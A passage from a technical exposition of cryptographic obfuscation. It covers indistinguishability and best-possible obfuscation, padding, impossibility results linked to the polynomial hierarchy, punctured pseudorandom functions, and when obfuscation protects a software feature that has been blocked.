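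Black-box obfuscators satisfy both definitions as well. Let B be a black-box obfuscator, and let P and Q be equivalent programs of the same size. An attacker trying to tell B(P) from B(Q) outputs a single bit, so the black-box definition supplies a simulator that only runs the program and outputs 1 about as often as the attacker does. P and Q give the simulator the same answers, and its only other information is their size, which is also the same. The simulator therefore behaves identically in both cases, so the attacker must behave almost identically on B(P) and B(Q).

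Both definitions help in practice. The iO definition is usually easier to use in a proof, and the best-possible definition helps a developer judge how useful the proof is.

### Padding

The comparison covers only programs of the same size as the obfuscator's input. A developer with a compact R may get very little from it, because the equivalent programs that hide more could all be larger. The developer can fix this by adding idle gates to R before obfuscating it.

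Say that R has 200,000 gates and some version E without the sensitive code would need a million. The developer adds 800,000 idle gates to R. The padded R now has the same size and behaviour as E, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable, and an attacker learns no more from the obfuscated R than from the obfuscated E. The developer doesn't have to write E, only to know that it exists and have an upper limit on its size.

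These gates enlarge the set of programs with which the definition compares R, so they help only if they are added before obfuscation. They don't hinder the attacker directly, as the unneeded statements in Diffie and Hellman's compiler were supposed to, because anyone who could see the gates would delete them.

Padding a program makes its obfuscated version larger. If an obfuscator's output grew with the square of its input, making R five times as large would make the result 25 times as large. The definition would be stronger if it compared O(P) with larger equivalent circuits, for instance ones twice as large as P or as large as O(P) itself. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that the definition could be written this way and all their results would still hold.

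iO would be as good as a black box if the program were padded to the size of its full table of answers, but for 128-bit inputs that table has 2^128 entries, and nobody can pad a program to that size.

### If a black-box obfuscation exists, iO is one

Padding leads to a surprisingly strong conclusion. Suppose that some black-box obfuscator B works for a particular kind of program and turns a program of size s into one of size q(s). Take a program P of this kind and pad it to size q(|P|). Now B(P) and the padded P have the same size and the same behaviour, so iO makes them indistinguishable:

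O(padded P) looks the same as O(B(P)).

Anyone who has B(P) can apply O to it, so an attacker learns nothing from O(B(P)) that they couldn't learn from B(P). From B(P), an attacker learns nothing beyond what running P would show. An attacker therefore learns nothing more than that from O(padded P) either, so O, with enough padding, is itself a black-box obfuscator for programs of this kind.

The argument doesn't require anyone to run B, so B could be impossibly slow or still undiscovered. The developer needs only an upper limit on the size of B's output. The argument also applies beyond black-box security. Bitansky and colleagues state the general version, that every indistinguishability obfuscator hides whatever any obfuscator can hide.

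The definition of iO guarantees nothing for programs that behave differently, but Barak and colleagues proved a related result for them. Suppose two programs of the same size contain different secret keys, and some other obfuscator makes it hard to tell which of them it was given. Then O, applied to suitably padded versions of the programs, makes it about equally hard. The proof again has the attacker apply O to the other obfuscator's output. This matters in practice because a developer usually wants to hide which key a program contains, and changing the key normally changes the program's behaviour.

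Garg and colleagues suggested applying the black-box consequence to security patches. When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack customers who haven't installed the patch. The vendor could send out an obfuscated patch first and replace it with a faster, unobfuscated one after most customers have updated. They offered this as a conjecture, since nobody had shown that the programs involved have black-box obfuscations.

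The argument requires that a black-box obfuscation exist, which can be a serious obstacle. When F is a PRF, the auxiliary-input theorems rule out the stronger kind of black-box obfuscation, and whether the original kind exists is still an open question, so a developer can't count on the argument.

### What decision diagrams reveal

Goldwasser and Rothblum give ordered binary decision diagrams as an example where the best possible obfuscation is easy to compute and hides almost nothing. Such a diagram is a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order, each at most once. Each box tests one bit, with one arrow to follow if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1, and every path ends in an output of 0 or 1.

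Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that, for a fixed order of the bits, every function has exactly one smallest diagram, and that a fast procedure reduces any diagram for the function to it. The procedure merges boxes that compute the same function and removes boxes whose two arrows lead to the same place. So a computer can quickly find a canonical form for these programs, but no one knows how to do that for general circuits.

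The obfuscator for diagrams reduces its input to the canonical form and publishes that form. Given any equivalent diagram, the simulator does the same and gets an identical result. The obfuscation is therefore perfect in the best-possible sense, even against learners with unlimited computing power and auxiliary input.

A point function outputs 1 on a single secret input p and 0 on everything else. A password check is the usual example. If p is 110, the smallest diagram has three boxes, which test whether the first bit is 1, the second is 1 and the third is 0. Failing any test leads straight to an output of 0. Reading the bit values that pass from top to bottom gives 110. A 128-bit password needs 128 boxes, and the attacker can read it off in 128 steps.

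Someone who can only run the program has to guess p, which is as hopeless as guessing a was in the 2001 proof. So this obfuscation falls far short of hiding what a black box would. No other obfuscator that outputs diagrams can do better, however slow it is, because the attacker can always reduce its output to the canonical form and read off p.

Goldwasser and Rothblum themselves call this separation weak, because it depends on requiring the output to be a diagram. A general circuit can instead store a scrambled version of p and compare it with a scrambled version of the input, so that p never appears. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) constructs efficient obfuscators of point functions as circuits, assuming a very strong one-way permutation (a one-way function that rearranges its inputs). These obfuscators meet a slightly relaxed black-box definition, in which the simulator may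 be wrong a little more often and may need more time the more accurate it has to be.

The padding argument means that a developer who has iO for circuits doesn't need Wee's construction. They can write the password check as a plain comparison with p, add enough idle gates and obfuscate it, and p will be as well hidden as it would be in Wee's version. Adding boxes to a diagram for the same function doesn't help, because every equivalent diagram reduces to the same 128 boxes, which expose p. Obfuscation protects the password only in the circuit case because the function has a circuit that hides p but no such diagram.

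### No protection where every version leaks

iO guarantees only that no other program of the same size and behaviour would hide more than the obfuscated one, not that it hides any particular amount. If every equivalent program leaks a secret, iO does not protect it. For example, even a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator, given the signature program that handled only personal messages, would output a program that still reveals the signing key.

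The same goes for a program whose behaviour people can work out completely with a large but polynomial number of queries. Publishing its code unchanged would technically count as a valid obfuscation. Garg and colleagues describe a company that has spent millions of dollars and hundreds of person-years on such a program and expects an obfuscator to give it some tangible protection. They regard this gap between the definitions and what companies expect as an open problem.

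To show that iO hides a particular secret, a developer has to find an equivalent program that doesn't contain it. Garg and colleagues do this by designing programs that have several equivalent forms. Their simplest example is witness encryption of a single bit. The program contains the bit and outputs it only if the user enters a correct solution to a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the program refuses every input whether the bit is 0 or 1. The two versions are then equivalent and the same size, so iO makes them indistinguishable, and the bit stays hidden even though it is written into the code.

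If the puzzle does have a solution, the two versions behave differently on that one input, so the definition of iO no longer covers them, even if finding the solution is infeasible. Barak and colleagues proposed a stronger definition for this situation, called differing-inputs obfuscation. Under this definition, anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart must also be able to find an input on which the originals differ.

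## Limits proved for best-possible obfuscation itself

The form of best-possible obfuscation that is equivalent to iO only has to withstand efficient attackers. A developer might want stronger protection, because a customer can keep a copy of the program for twenty years and then attack it with newer computers and algorithms. Ordered decision diagrams have an obfuscator that withstands even attackers with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that general programs have no such obfuscator unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect.

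### The polynomial hierarchy

The polynomial hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. P, at the bottom, contains the questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP and coNP make up the first level. A typical NP question is whether there is an input on which a given circuit outputs 1. Any such input proves that the answer is yes. A typical coNP question is whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input. One counterexample proves that the answer is no, but no known kind of short proof works whenever the answer is yes.

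One second-level question is whether there is a smaller circuit that agrees with a given one on every input. Even someone given a candidate circuit must still check that it agrees on every input, which is a coNP question. Each further level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, an efficient procedure could rewrite any question with three or ten alternations as one with two. If P equalled NP, the hierarchy would collapse to P, because a fast method for answering "there is" questions could also answer "for every" questions by looking for a counterexample, and so could remove the alternations one at a time.

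Nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Most researchers believe they do (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related statement, Valiant's conjecture (VP ≠ VNP). The conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and has been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

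### Short proofs that a formula has no solution

The theorem applies even to 3-CNF formulas, a very simple kind of circuit. A 3-CNF formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, where each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The formula outputs 1 if every condition holds, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of the variables makes it output 1. For a formula with 1,000 variables, a satisfying assignment is a proof of satisfiability only 1,000 bits long. The obvious way to show that no satisfying assignment exists is to check all 2^1000 possible assignments.

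Suppose O is a perfect best-possible obfuscator for these formulas that never changes what a formula computes. By the definition, there is an efficient simulator S for the empty learner. Given a formula Q, S outputs each possible circuit with exactly the same probability as O does given any equivalent formula of the same size. S(Q, r) denotes the output of S on Q when its random bits are r.

Let φ be an unsatisfiable formula. To prove that it is unsatisfiable, first write down another formula ψ of the same size that obviously is. We can do this by taking three variables and listing all eight possible conditions on them. Any assignment breaks exactly one of the eight, and repeating some of them brings ψ up to the right size. The proof, or witness, is then a pair of random strings (r, r') such that

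S(φ, r) = S(ψ, r').

Anyone can check the witness by running S twice and comparing the two circuits.

*Completeness.* Every unsatisfiable φ has a witness. The formulas φ and ψ have the same size and are equivalent, since both output 0 on every input. S(φ) and S(ψ) therefore both have the same distribution as O(ψ). Any circuit that O can make from ψ is a possible output of S on either formula, so suitable strings r and r' exist. They may be extremely hard to find, but for NP it is enough that they exist and are short.

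*Soundness.* A satisfiable φ has no witness. Every circuit that O makes from φ outputs 1 on some input, and no circuit that O makes from ψ ever does, so no circuit is a possible output of both O(φ) and O(ψ). The same is true of S(φ) and S(ψ), because they have the same distributions as O(φ) and O(ψ), respectively.

Unsatisfiability of 3-CNF formulas is as hard as any problem in coNP. If unsatisfiability had short proofs, NP would equal coNP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its first level. The checker runs only S, not the obfuscator O, so the theorem also covers obfuscators that take unlimited time.

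The proof needs only one circuit that can result from obfuscating either formula. *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) uses this to rule out much weaker obfuscators. If the obfuscator O is efficient, the checker can run O in place of S. If O also never makes a mistake, and any two equivalent circuits of the same size have at least one possible obfuscation in common, then NP = coNP. This holds even if an unlimited attacker could tell the two circuits' obfuscations apart 99.9999% of the time. So unless NP = coNP, every efficient, error-free obfuscator has pairs of equivalent programs whose obfuscations an unlimited attacker can tell apart with certainty.

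### Allowing small errors

An imperfect obfuscator could still be useful, so suppose that the statistical distance between O(P) and S(Q) may be up to 1/10 when P and Q are equivalent and of the same size. The statistical distance between two sources is the largest advantage any test, however slow, can have in telling them apart. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

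If two 3-CNF formulas of the same size, φ₁ and φ₂, are equivalent, then S(φ₁) and S(φ₂) are each within 1/10 of O(φ₁), so they are at most 2/10 apart, which is less than 1/3. If the formulas are not equivalent, O(φ₁) and O(φ₂) compute different functions and are almost 1 apart. Since S(φ₁) is within 1/10 of O(φ₁), and S(φ₂) is within 1/10 of O(φ₂), S(φ₁) and S(φ₂) are about 8/10 apart, which is more than 2/3.

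Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent now amounts to deciding whether two sources of circuits are close together or far apart. Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan had shown that this second problem has a statistical zero-knowledge proof, in which an all-powerful prover convinces an efficient checker of a claim by answering its questions and reveals almost nothing beyond the claim's truth. Deciding equivalence of 3-CNF formulas is as hard as any problem in coNP, and results from the 1980s and early 1990s show that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level if a problem that hard has such a proof.

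An efficient iO is also best-possible, so the same conclusion holds for any efficient iO that is secure against unlimited attackers. Goldwasser and Rothblum describe this as the first impossibility result for iO that doesn't rely on an idealised setting. Their proofs also show roughly which classes of circuits can still be obfuscated with statistical security. A fast way to compute a canonical form is sufficient, as with decision diagrams, and a statistical zero-knowledge proof of equivalence is necessary.

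Letting the obfuscator make mistakes doesn't help much. Volkovich considers an obfuscator that produces a wrong circuit with probability ε, and whose obfuscations of equivalent programs are up to δ apart. The hierarchy still collapses if (1 − 2ε)² is greater than δ. For example, if the obfuscator produces a wrong circuit one time in ten, the hierarchy collapses for every δ below 0.64. Brakerski, Brzuska and Fleischhacker studied circuits that may be wrong on some inputs, which would be good enough for many cryptographic uses, in *On Statistically Secure Obfuscation with Approximate Correctness* (2016). They found that a statistically secure obfuscator of this kind would imply either the same collapse or that one-way functions don't exist.

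### If P equals NP

If P equals NP, the alphabetical obfuscator becomes fast, and so perfectly best-possible, because it can find its output one bit at a time. For each bit, it checks whether some circuit of the right size agrees with the original program on every input and has a description that starts with the bits fixed so far, followed by a 0. If so, the next bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each check answers a second-level question, and all such questions are easy if P equals NP. A circuit with a 10,000-bit description takes 10,000 checks.

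This doesn't conflict with the collapse theorem. A statistically secure obfuscator would collapse the hierarchy, but if P = NP, the hierarchy has already collapsed. Since P = NP implies that an efficient perfect obfuscator exists, proving that none exists would also prove that P and NP differ. An efficient perfect obfuscator implies NP = coNP, but Volkovich leaves open whether it would also imply P = NP.

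Such an obfuscator would be nearly useless to a developer. If P equals NP, an attacker with any circuit that checks a password can find the password one bit at a time, by testing whether any accepted input starts with the bits chosen so far. The obfuscator would perfectly hide which of several equivalent programs it was given, but developers could not keep a password or key secret in any program.

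For the same reason, iO alone can't guarantee that one-way functions exist. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues showed in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that it does under one more assumption, roughly that no efficient randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP. If the obfuscator also never errs, one such function is f, where f(r) is the obfuscation, using random bits r, of a circuit Z that always outputs 0.

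Anyone who could invert f could test whether a formula C is satisfiable by obfuscating C, padded to the size of Z, and trying to invert f on the result. If C is unsatisfiable, it is equivalent to Z, so the obfuscated circuit looks like a value of f and the inversion often works. If C is satisfiable, no choice of r turns Z into that circuit, so the inversion always fails. Repeating the test a few times shows which is the case. For obfuscators that sometimes err, Komargodski and colleagues use a more complicated function that obfuscates Z twice.

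### Unlimited time for the obfuscator

The alphabetical obfuscator satisfies the definition of iO even if P and NP differ, but to be best-possible it would also need an efficient simulator. Because the obfuscator has only one possible output for each program, the simulator would have to produce that exact circuit almost every time. Comparing the simulator's outputs on a formula φ and an unsatisfiable formula ψ would then show whether φ is satisfiable. The alphabetical obfuscator is therefore best-possible only if satisfiability is easy to decide.

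Other slow best-possible obfuscators would also provide most of what an efficient one needs. Goldwasser and Rothblum observe that the simulator of a perfectly best-possible obfuscator could replace it, however slow the obfuscator, because the simulator is fast and has the same output distribution. If security holds only against efficient attackers, the simulator's output must still pass every efficient test that the real obfuscation passes. One such test runs the circuit on a chosen input and compares the answer with the original program's. The simulator's circuits must therefore be correct on any particular input, except with negligible probability.

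The constructions of efficient iO since 2013 are best-possible if their assumptions hold, but nobody knows an unconditional construction, even a slow one.

### Programs that consult a random oracle

Goldwasser and Rothblum also proved an impossibility result for efficient attackers, but in an idealised setting where everyone can query a random oracle, a public function R whose values are random. Circuits query R through special gates, and an attacker who runs a circuit can see every query it makes. Cryptographers often use this setting to model hash functions, which turn any input into a short, random-looking string.

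The circuits in the proof are password checks. Each one accepts only one input, p, and contains a random string s, called the pad, and the value y = R(p, s). On input x, the circuit looks up R(x, s) and outputs 1 if it equals y. We assume for simplicity that R never gives two inputs the same value. Two circuits with the same p but different pads are then equivalent and the same size, so a best-possible obfuscator would have to hide which pad it was given.

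It can't do this, because the obfuscator has only s and y and doesn't know p either. If the obfuscated circuit could process a random input x without looking up R(x, s), it couldn't distinguish x from p and would give the same output on both. But it has to output 0 on x and 1 on p, so it must look up R(x, s), except with negligible probability.

To test whether the pad is s, an attacker runs the obfuscated circuit on a random x and checks whether it queries R at (x, s). If the pad is s, it almost always does. If the circuit has a different 128-bit pad and makes a million queries, the probability that it queries (x, s) by chance is at most about 3 × 10^−33. The attack also rules out iO and black-box obfuscation for these circuits.

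This attack reveals the pad and nothing about p. Goldwasser and Rothblum argue that this still matters, because an obfuscator should also remove irrelevant information, such as embarrassing comments or signs of a bug. Earlier obfuscators for password checks in the same setting took p itself as input. Here p is hidden from the obfuscator as well, so it cannot rebuild the check with a fresh pad.

The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary programs, because they have no visible oracle queries. A real hash function is made of gates like the rest of the circuit, so the obfuscator can rewrite those gates together with everything around them. An attacker may then be unable to find where the circuit computes the hash of (x, s). Goldwasser and Rothblum thought that other cryptographic tools could replace R's role in hiding p, but they saw no replacement for the visible queries. They concluded that even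 an obfuscator that works on every password-checking circuit would need a way to hide complex internal computations, which in 2007 seemed to require a significant advance. Secure iO for circuits would provide a way to hide them. If no two inputs had the same hash, circuits with different pads would still be equivalent, and iO would hide the pad.

### What an unlimited attacker could find out

A restricted program R contains the full function F, and a stripped program E is padded to the same size as R. An attacker with unlimited time and an obfuscated copy of R can run the obfuscator on every program of that size with every possible random string, and list the programs that could have produced the copy. The list will include R. With statistical security, it would also include E, with nearly the same probability of having produced the copy, so even this attacker would learn almost nothing about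 F that E doesn't reveal. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no obfuscator can guarantee this for every pair of equivalent programs, although it may still hold for a particular R and E.

Even an attacker with limited time can be too strong for obfuscation. Volkovich considers efficient attackers who can also learn instantly whether a given table of outputs has a circuit of a given size. This problem is in NP, and nobody knows exactly how hard it is. With these answers, the attacker could run an obfuscator backwards reasonably often: given a circuit made from P, it could find random bits that make the obfuscator turn P into that circuit. If P and an equivalent program Q never had an obfuscation in common, finding such bits would prove that the circuit came from P. An error-free obfuscator that is secure against this attacker must therefore give equivalent programs some obfuscations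 in common, which again implies NP = coNP.

So a general-purpose obfuscator can protect a restriction only against attackers with limited computing power. With 128 random bits, trying every random string on even one candidate program takes 2^128 runs, but a better algorithm might need far fewer, and the developer can't recall copies that customers already have. Deleting the code before release avoids this risk if the blocked answers are stored data unrelated to the permitted ones, such as the text of extra chapters. No attacker, however powerful, can recover that data from a program that doesn't contain it.

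## When a blocked feature stays blocked

Deleting the blocked code before release is safe but often takes a lot of work, so Garg and colleagues propose iO as a substitute. The developer switches the feature off at the interface, which is easy, and then releases an obfuscated copy. They argue that, by the definition of iO, nobody can tell this copy from an obfuscation of an equivalent program that never had the sensitive parts. This argument works for some restrictions but not others, depending on conditions it leaves out.

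### The argument step by step

Let O be an indistinguishability obfuscator and x* a blocked input. Suppose some efficient attack on O(R) produces a program that computes F(x*) with probability p.

1. The stripped program E gives the same output as R on every input, including the refusals.
2. Idle gates bring R and E to the same size.
3. By the definition of iO, no efficient test tells O(R) from O(E) with more than a negligible advantage.
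4. The attack therefore works on O(E) with probability at least p, less a negligible amount. Otherwise, running the attack and checking whether it succeeded would tell the two apart.
5. Anyone who has E can obfuscate it and then run the attack, so E alone is enough to compute F(x*) with about the same probability.
6. If no efficient algorithm can compute F(x*) from E, then p must be negligible.

For example, if an attack succeeds on O(R) 30% of the time and the obfuscator's error is at most 2^−100, the same attack succeeds on O(E) with probability at least 0.3 − 2^−100. If that is impossible because E doesn't contain what the attack looks for, then no attack can succeed on O(R) 30% of the time.

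E must lack the blocked code. *OML* (2024) uses iO to argue that nobody can remove the authorisation check from an AI model that works properly only with its owner's signature. But the two equivalent circuits in that proof both contain the whole model. An attack that recovered the model equally well from either circuit wouldn't contradict iO, so the proof doesn't establish its conclusion.

### Why someone must be able to check the attack

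The fourth step turns an attack into a test, which must be efficient because the iO guarantee covers only efficient tests. The test runs the attack on the program it receives, runs the resulting program on x*, and compares the output with F(x*).

The test can use F(x*) even though the attacker doesn't know it, because the test is only a device in the proof. In one of Garg and colleagues' formal definitions, one algorithm outputs both programs along with a note that the test can use. The note can contain F(x*) or all of F.

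If there are 2^100 blocked inputs, the test can't check them all, but it can pick one at random. Suppose the attack succeeds 30% of the time, meaning it produces a program that is right on at least 1% of the blocked inputs. Then the test passes at least 0.3% of the time on O(R), and so also on O(E), minus a negligible amount. The developer has to show that nobody could pass that often using E. The developer can't show this if F outputs "no" on 999 blocked inputs out of 1,000, because a program that always outputs "no" would nearly always pass. The test might avoid this problem by picking only from the blocked inputs where F outputs "yes".

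Some kinds of success can't be checked efficiently. Suppose the attacker's goal is to possess a string that determines F(x*). Saving a copy of O(R) may be enough, because someone with unlimited time could search for the programs that O might have turned into that copy. A copy of O(E) may not be enough. The attacker could then succeed every time with O(R) and never with O(E), and iO would still be secure, because no efficient test can detect the difference. So the customer may have the blocked feature on their disk in a form they can't use.

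A feature that composes music is a less extreme case. A thief would be happy with music as good as F's, even if no note matched. The proof covers this kind of theft only if there is an efficient way to recognise good music.

### The stripped program only has to exist

Barak raises an obvious objection to such arguments, which is that if we knew an equivalent program that didn't leak the secret, we could release that one instead.

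The developer may know that such a program exists without having it. Real software often uses one general routine for both permitted and blocked features, and a programmer would have to redesign that routine so that it could handle only the permitted ones. The argument holds without this work, but the developer needs an upper limit on E's size to decide how much padding to add.

That limit doesn't always require the developer to pad R before obfuscating it. If a block of gates in R affects the output only on blocked inputs, replacing each of those gates with an idle one gives an E of exactly the same size.

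The last step of the argument also needs care, because an attacker who already has F doesn't need E. Cryptographers deal with this by choosing F at random from a family, usually by choosing a fresh key, so that no attacker can have it in advance. A commercial feature has no such key, so a rival company that could write the same feature from scratch in six months can still do so. The argument shows only that the obfuscated R saves the rival no more work than E would.

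### A pseudorandom function with one blocked input

The argument works very well when F is a Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali PRF, in which each input bit selects the left or right half of a generator's output. These halves, which we call seeds, form a tree with the key at the root, and we label each seed with the bits read so far. With 3-bit inputs, the level below the key has seeds 0 and 1, and the eight outputs are seeds 000 to 111.

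Suppose the developer blocks input 110. R contains the key and a check that refuses 110. Without obfuscation, an attacker can read the key and compute F(110) by applying the generator three times.

E contains three seeds instead of the key:

| Seed in E | Outputs it gives | Generator steps for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 2 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 0 |

These are all seven permitted outputs. None of the three seeds leads to 110, because the only seeds above it in the tree are 11, 1 and the key itself. Cryptographers call this puncturing the PRF at 110.

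The blocked output still looks random to someone who has E. To show this, we replace the seeds along the path with random strings, one step at a time. The key is random and E doesn't contain it, so no efficient test can distinguish seeds 0 and 1 from two independent random strings, and we can replace them with such strings. Seed 1 is now random and absent from E, so we can do the same with seeds 10 and 11, and then with 110 and 111. After these three replacements, the output at 110 is a random string independent of the three seeds in E.

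If each replacement changes an attacker's chance of success by at most 2^−100, and the obfuscator's error is also at most 2^−100, then an attacker with O(R) finds a 128-bit F(110) with probability at most

2^−100 + 3 × 2^−100 + 2^−128,

which is just over 2^−98. The last term is the chance of a lucky guess.

The method scales well. With 128-bit inputs, E needs one 16-byte seed for each of the tree's 128 levels, for a total of 2 kilobytes.

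Since E is easy to write here, the developer could release the three seeds without obfuscating anything. But the seeds reveal which input is blocked, as Boneh, Lewi and Wu point out in *Constraining Pseudorandom Functions Privately*. Anyone who sees seeds 0, 10 and 111 can work out that the blocked input is 110.

iO can hide the restriction itself. The program contains two PRF keys, one real and one fake, and uses the fake key to answer blocked inputs instead of refusing them. Both kinds of answer look random, so the user can't tell which inputs are blocked. In one example, a company gives an employee a program that authorises spending requests up to $500. For larger requests, the program produces invalid authorisations that the employee can't tell from valid ones, so the limit stays confidential.

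The proof for a single blocked input requires only ordinary security from the obfuscator, but for general checks, Boneh and colleagues have to assume that attacks on the obfuscator take nearly exponential time.

A developer who blocks many inputs also has to consider an attacker who studies the program before choosing a target. In *Adaptively Secure Constrained Pseudorandom Functions*, Hofheinz, Kamath and colleagues (2014) note that all earlier proofs for general checks assumed that the attacker names the target in advance, and they set out to remove this limitation. For short lists, a simple fix is to guess the target in the proof, which multiplies the bound by the number of blocked inputs. With 1,000 blocked inputs, a bound of 2^−98 becomes about 2^−88.

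Selling two editions can undo the protection completely. Suppose a second edition blocks 011 instead of 110. Its stripped program contains seeds 1, 00 and 010, and seed 1 is enough to compute F(110). A customer who buys both editions can compute F on every input just by running them. The developer can protect only the inputs that every edition blocks.

### The toy function

In the toy case, F(x) = 3x + 1 mod 8 and the developer blocks 6 and 7, so E can be the table of the six permitted answers. After padding, O(R) and O(E) are indistinguishable. Every step of the argument holds except the last.

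An attacker who suspects a rule of the form ax + b mod 8 needs just two entries from the table. F(0) = 1 gives b = 1, and F(1) = 4 then gives a = 3. The other four entries confirm the rule, which gives F(6) = 19 mod 8 = 3 and F(7) = 22 mod 8 = 6.

The six answers alone don't determine the other two, since there are 64 ways to fill in the missing entries with numbers from 0 to 7. Only one of them follows the straight-line rule, but an attacker needs some reason to expect a rule. Even an attacker who knows only that F never gives the same answer twice can work out that the missing answers are 3 and 6, and has an even chance of putting them in the right order.

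If the developer had filled the table by rolling an eight-sided die, the attacker's chance would fall to one in 64, even with the same obfuscator and check.

### Reaching a blocked answer through permitted inputs

The toy attack relies on a pattern in F, but sometimes the user can get the blocked result simply by asking for something else.

A user can sometimes complete a blocked task by combining permitted steps. Suppose the trial version of a photo editor blocks exports larger than one megapixel but allows cropping. The owner of a 24-megapixel photo can crop it into 24 pieces, export each one, and join them in another program. The same attack works on E, which must also export those pieces because it behaves exactly like R.

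The steps needn't look like parts of the blocked task. In the simplest form of the RSA signature scheme, F(x) = x^d mod N, where d is secret. Raising F(x) to a public power e, mod N, gives back x. Take N = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, and suppose R is blocked from signing 5. The attacker picks the number 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33, and asks for a signature on 7. R returns 28. Dividing by 2 gives 14, which is F(5).

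With realistic key sizes, the attacker can disguise the blocked message in enormously many ways, and each disguised version looks like a random number, so no check on x can catch them without refusing nearly every input. Practical schemes hash the message before signing it, which destroys the relation between the signatures on 5 and 7. That fix changes F and doesn't involve obfuscation.

Other checks block an input but miss a different way of writing it. Suppose the toy program accepts numbers up to 15 but still blocks only 6 and 7. Then F(14) = 43 mod 8 = 3, the same as F(6), and F(15) = 46 mod 8 = 6, the same as F(7). An obfuscator has to preserve this mistake, because it preserves R's behaviour on every input.

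Here the developer can reduce the input to its remainder mod 8 before checking it. A similar fix works whenever a fast procedure converts all versions of an input to one standard form. This fix isn't generally available for a program that runs users' scripts but must refuse those that compute a particular function. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can identify exactly those scripts, so the check will miss some or refuse harmless ones.

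### Functions that people can learn from queries

An attacker may also be able to reconstruct F from enough permitted answers. Suppose F is a polynomial of degree 20 modulo a 128-bit prime. A standard formula computes every other value of F from any 21 of them, so the attacker could recover all of F even if the developer blocked all but 21 inputs.

The values of a pseudorandom function (PRF) are hard to predict, because anyone who could predict them could tell the function from a random one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses this fact to show that a learnable class of functions cannot contain a PRF.

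*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a rough converse. If a standard class of circuits contains no PRFs, then some learning circuit can reconstruct every function in the class from queries, with few errors. The theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find that learning circuit. It also doesn't help a developer whose feature belongs to a class that contains PRFs, because such a class also contains many learnable functions. Nobody can prove whether a typical commercial feature is learnable.

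Learning from queries doesn't automatically defeat a restriction. The attacker can query only the permitted inputs, and most learning methods promise accuracy only on inputs like the ones they have seen. A learner that is right on 99% of all inputs may be wrong on precisely the few that matter. To compute blocked answers, it has to extrapolate, as it can with a polynomial. (Training a new AI model on another model's answers, called distillation, raises the same question.)

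Garg and colleagues remark that publishing a learnable program unchanged would technically count as a valid obfuscation, but this needs a qualification when the program has a blocked feature. R's code contains F behind a check, and R's answers may not reveal F(x*), so publishing R unchanged could leak something that queries don't. The developer can safely publish the program that a learner reconstructs from R's answers alone. This is a stripped program E, since the learner saw only those answers. So when R is learnable, its permitted features can be copied, but its blocked features may still be safe.

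### When the stripped program is huge or unknown

A PRF key punctured at one input is small, but it grows with the number of blocked inputs if they are scattered around the tree. If the developer blocks 2^20 (about a million) inputs of 128 bits each, E may need 2^20 × 108 seeds, which take up 1.8 gigabytes. R needs only the key and a list of the blocked inputs, which take up about 17 megabytes, or much less if a short formula generates the list. To use the argument, the developer would have to pad R to the size of E and then obfuscate the result.

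Blocking half of all inputs can be trivial or infeasible, depending on which half is blocked. If the blocked inputs are those that start with 1, E needs only the seed at 0. If a formula scatters the blocked inputs at random, E needs something like 2^126 seeds or more, and no padding can reach that size.

That is only one way of writing E, and smaller ones may exist for other PRFs. Boneh and colleagues cite constructions in which a short key works on exactly the inputs that pass a given circuit. One of them rests on standard lattice assumptions, the family that includes LWE, but it is secure only if the developer releases no more than one restricted key. A developer who expects to block a complicated set of inputs should therefore consider the size of E when choosing F.

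In other cases, the program seems to need the secret to give the permitted answers. Barak's holiday program needs the decryption key for the emails about the urgent project, and the same key decrypts the private ones. With ordinary encryption, there is no obvious way to write an equivalent program without the key.

Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the encryption. The sender encrypts each email twice, under two different public keys, and attaches a proof that both copies contain the same message. The proof reveals nothing else about the message. The released program checks the proof, decrypts the first copy with the first secret key, and shows the email if it concerns the project. A second program does the same with the second copy and the second key. The two programs are equivalent, and each contains only one of the keys.

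We compare two possible private emails, "yes" and "no", both of which the program refuses. To show that the colleague can't tell which one arrived, we start with "yes" in both copies.

- The program contains only the first key, so we can change the second copy to "no" and nobody will notice.
- We swap in the program that uses the second key, and iO hides the swap.
- The first key is no longer in the program, so we can change the first copy to "no" as well.
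- We swap the original program back in.

The email now contains "no", and the colleague couldn't have detected any of the changes. Halfway through the changes, the two copies differ, so the attached proof has to be fake. Garg and colleagues use a proof system in which a fake proof can exist for that one email and no other. Both programs refuse that email whichever copy they read, so they remain equivalent, as iO requires.

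Each program in this proof contains a readable key, so neither is safe to release unobfuscated. Obfuscation protects them by hiding which key is inside. A chain of equivalent programs can therefore serve in place of a single stripped program with everything removed, if each secret is missing from one of them.

### A test for a planned restriction

A developer can decide whether to rely on iO by imagining that the attacker receives the complete source code of E. The restriction is safe, assuming that the obfuscator is secure, if three things are true:

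- E gives the same output as R on every input, including oddly written ones and ones that nobody expects.
- The developer knows an upper limit on E's size and can afford to pad R to that limit.
- An attacker who has E's source code, every other edition of the product and general knowledge of the subject still can't compute the blocked answers, or anything close enough to be useful.

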